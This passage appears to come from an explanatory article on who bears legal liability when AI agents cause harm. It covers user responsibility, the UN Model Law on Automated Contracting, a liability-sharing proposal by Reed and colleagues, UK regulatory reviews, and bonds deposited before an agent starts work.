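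Existing law can hold users responsible for what their AI agents do, whether an agent is treated like a machine or like a person appointed to act on the user's behalf. Reed and colleagues note that this responsibility has limits in either case, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took against them. The less predictable an agent is, the more easily its owner can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

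The law is clearer about contracts. The United Nations Model Law on Automated Contracting is a template that countries can adopt. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for the deals the system makes, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in a way its user did not intend. The shop would have to pay for its umbrellas, unless the order was so strange that the seller should have questioned it. This rule protects people who trade with agents in good faith, but it doesn't settle whether the weather company owes the shop anything.

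Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business that uses the agent mainly responsible. Developers and other suppliers would share responsibility according to what each contributed to the risk, what they knew, how much control they had and what they could have done to prevent the harm. The research received funding from Microsoft, although the proposal would place more responsibility on companies like Microsoft. The proposal would spread losses more fairly than blaming the last company in the chain, but a court would need reliable records from every company to work out each one's share.

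British institutions are still working out who is responsible for what AI agents do. A review for the Financial Conduct Authority acknowledged in 2026 that delegating decisions to agents could leave regulators unable to identify who is responsible. In January, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, asked for comments on a draft statement of how the law of England and Wales applies to harm caused by AI.

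None of these rules helps a victim who cannot find the agent's owner, or who finds the owner in a country that ignores foreign judgments. The four-layer plan avoids both problems by requiring a bond, deposited before the agent starts work. The shop could recover its loss from the weather company's deposit without tracing anyone, if the deposit was large enough and both agents traded in a market whose operator held it.
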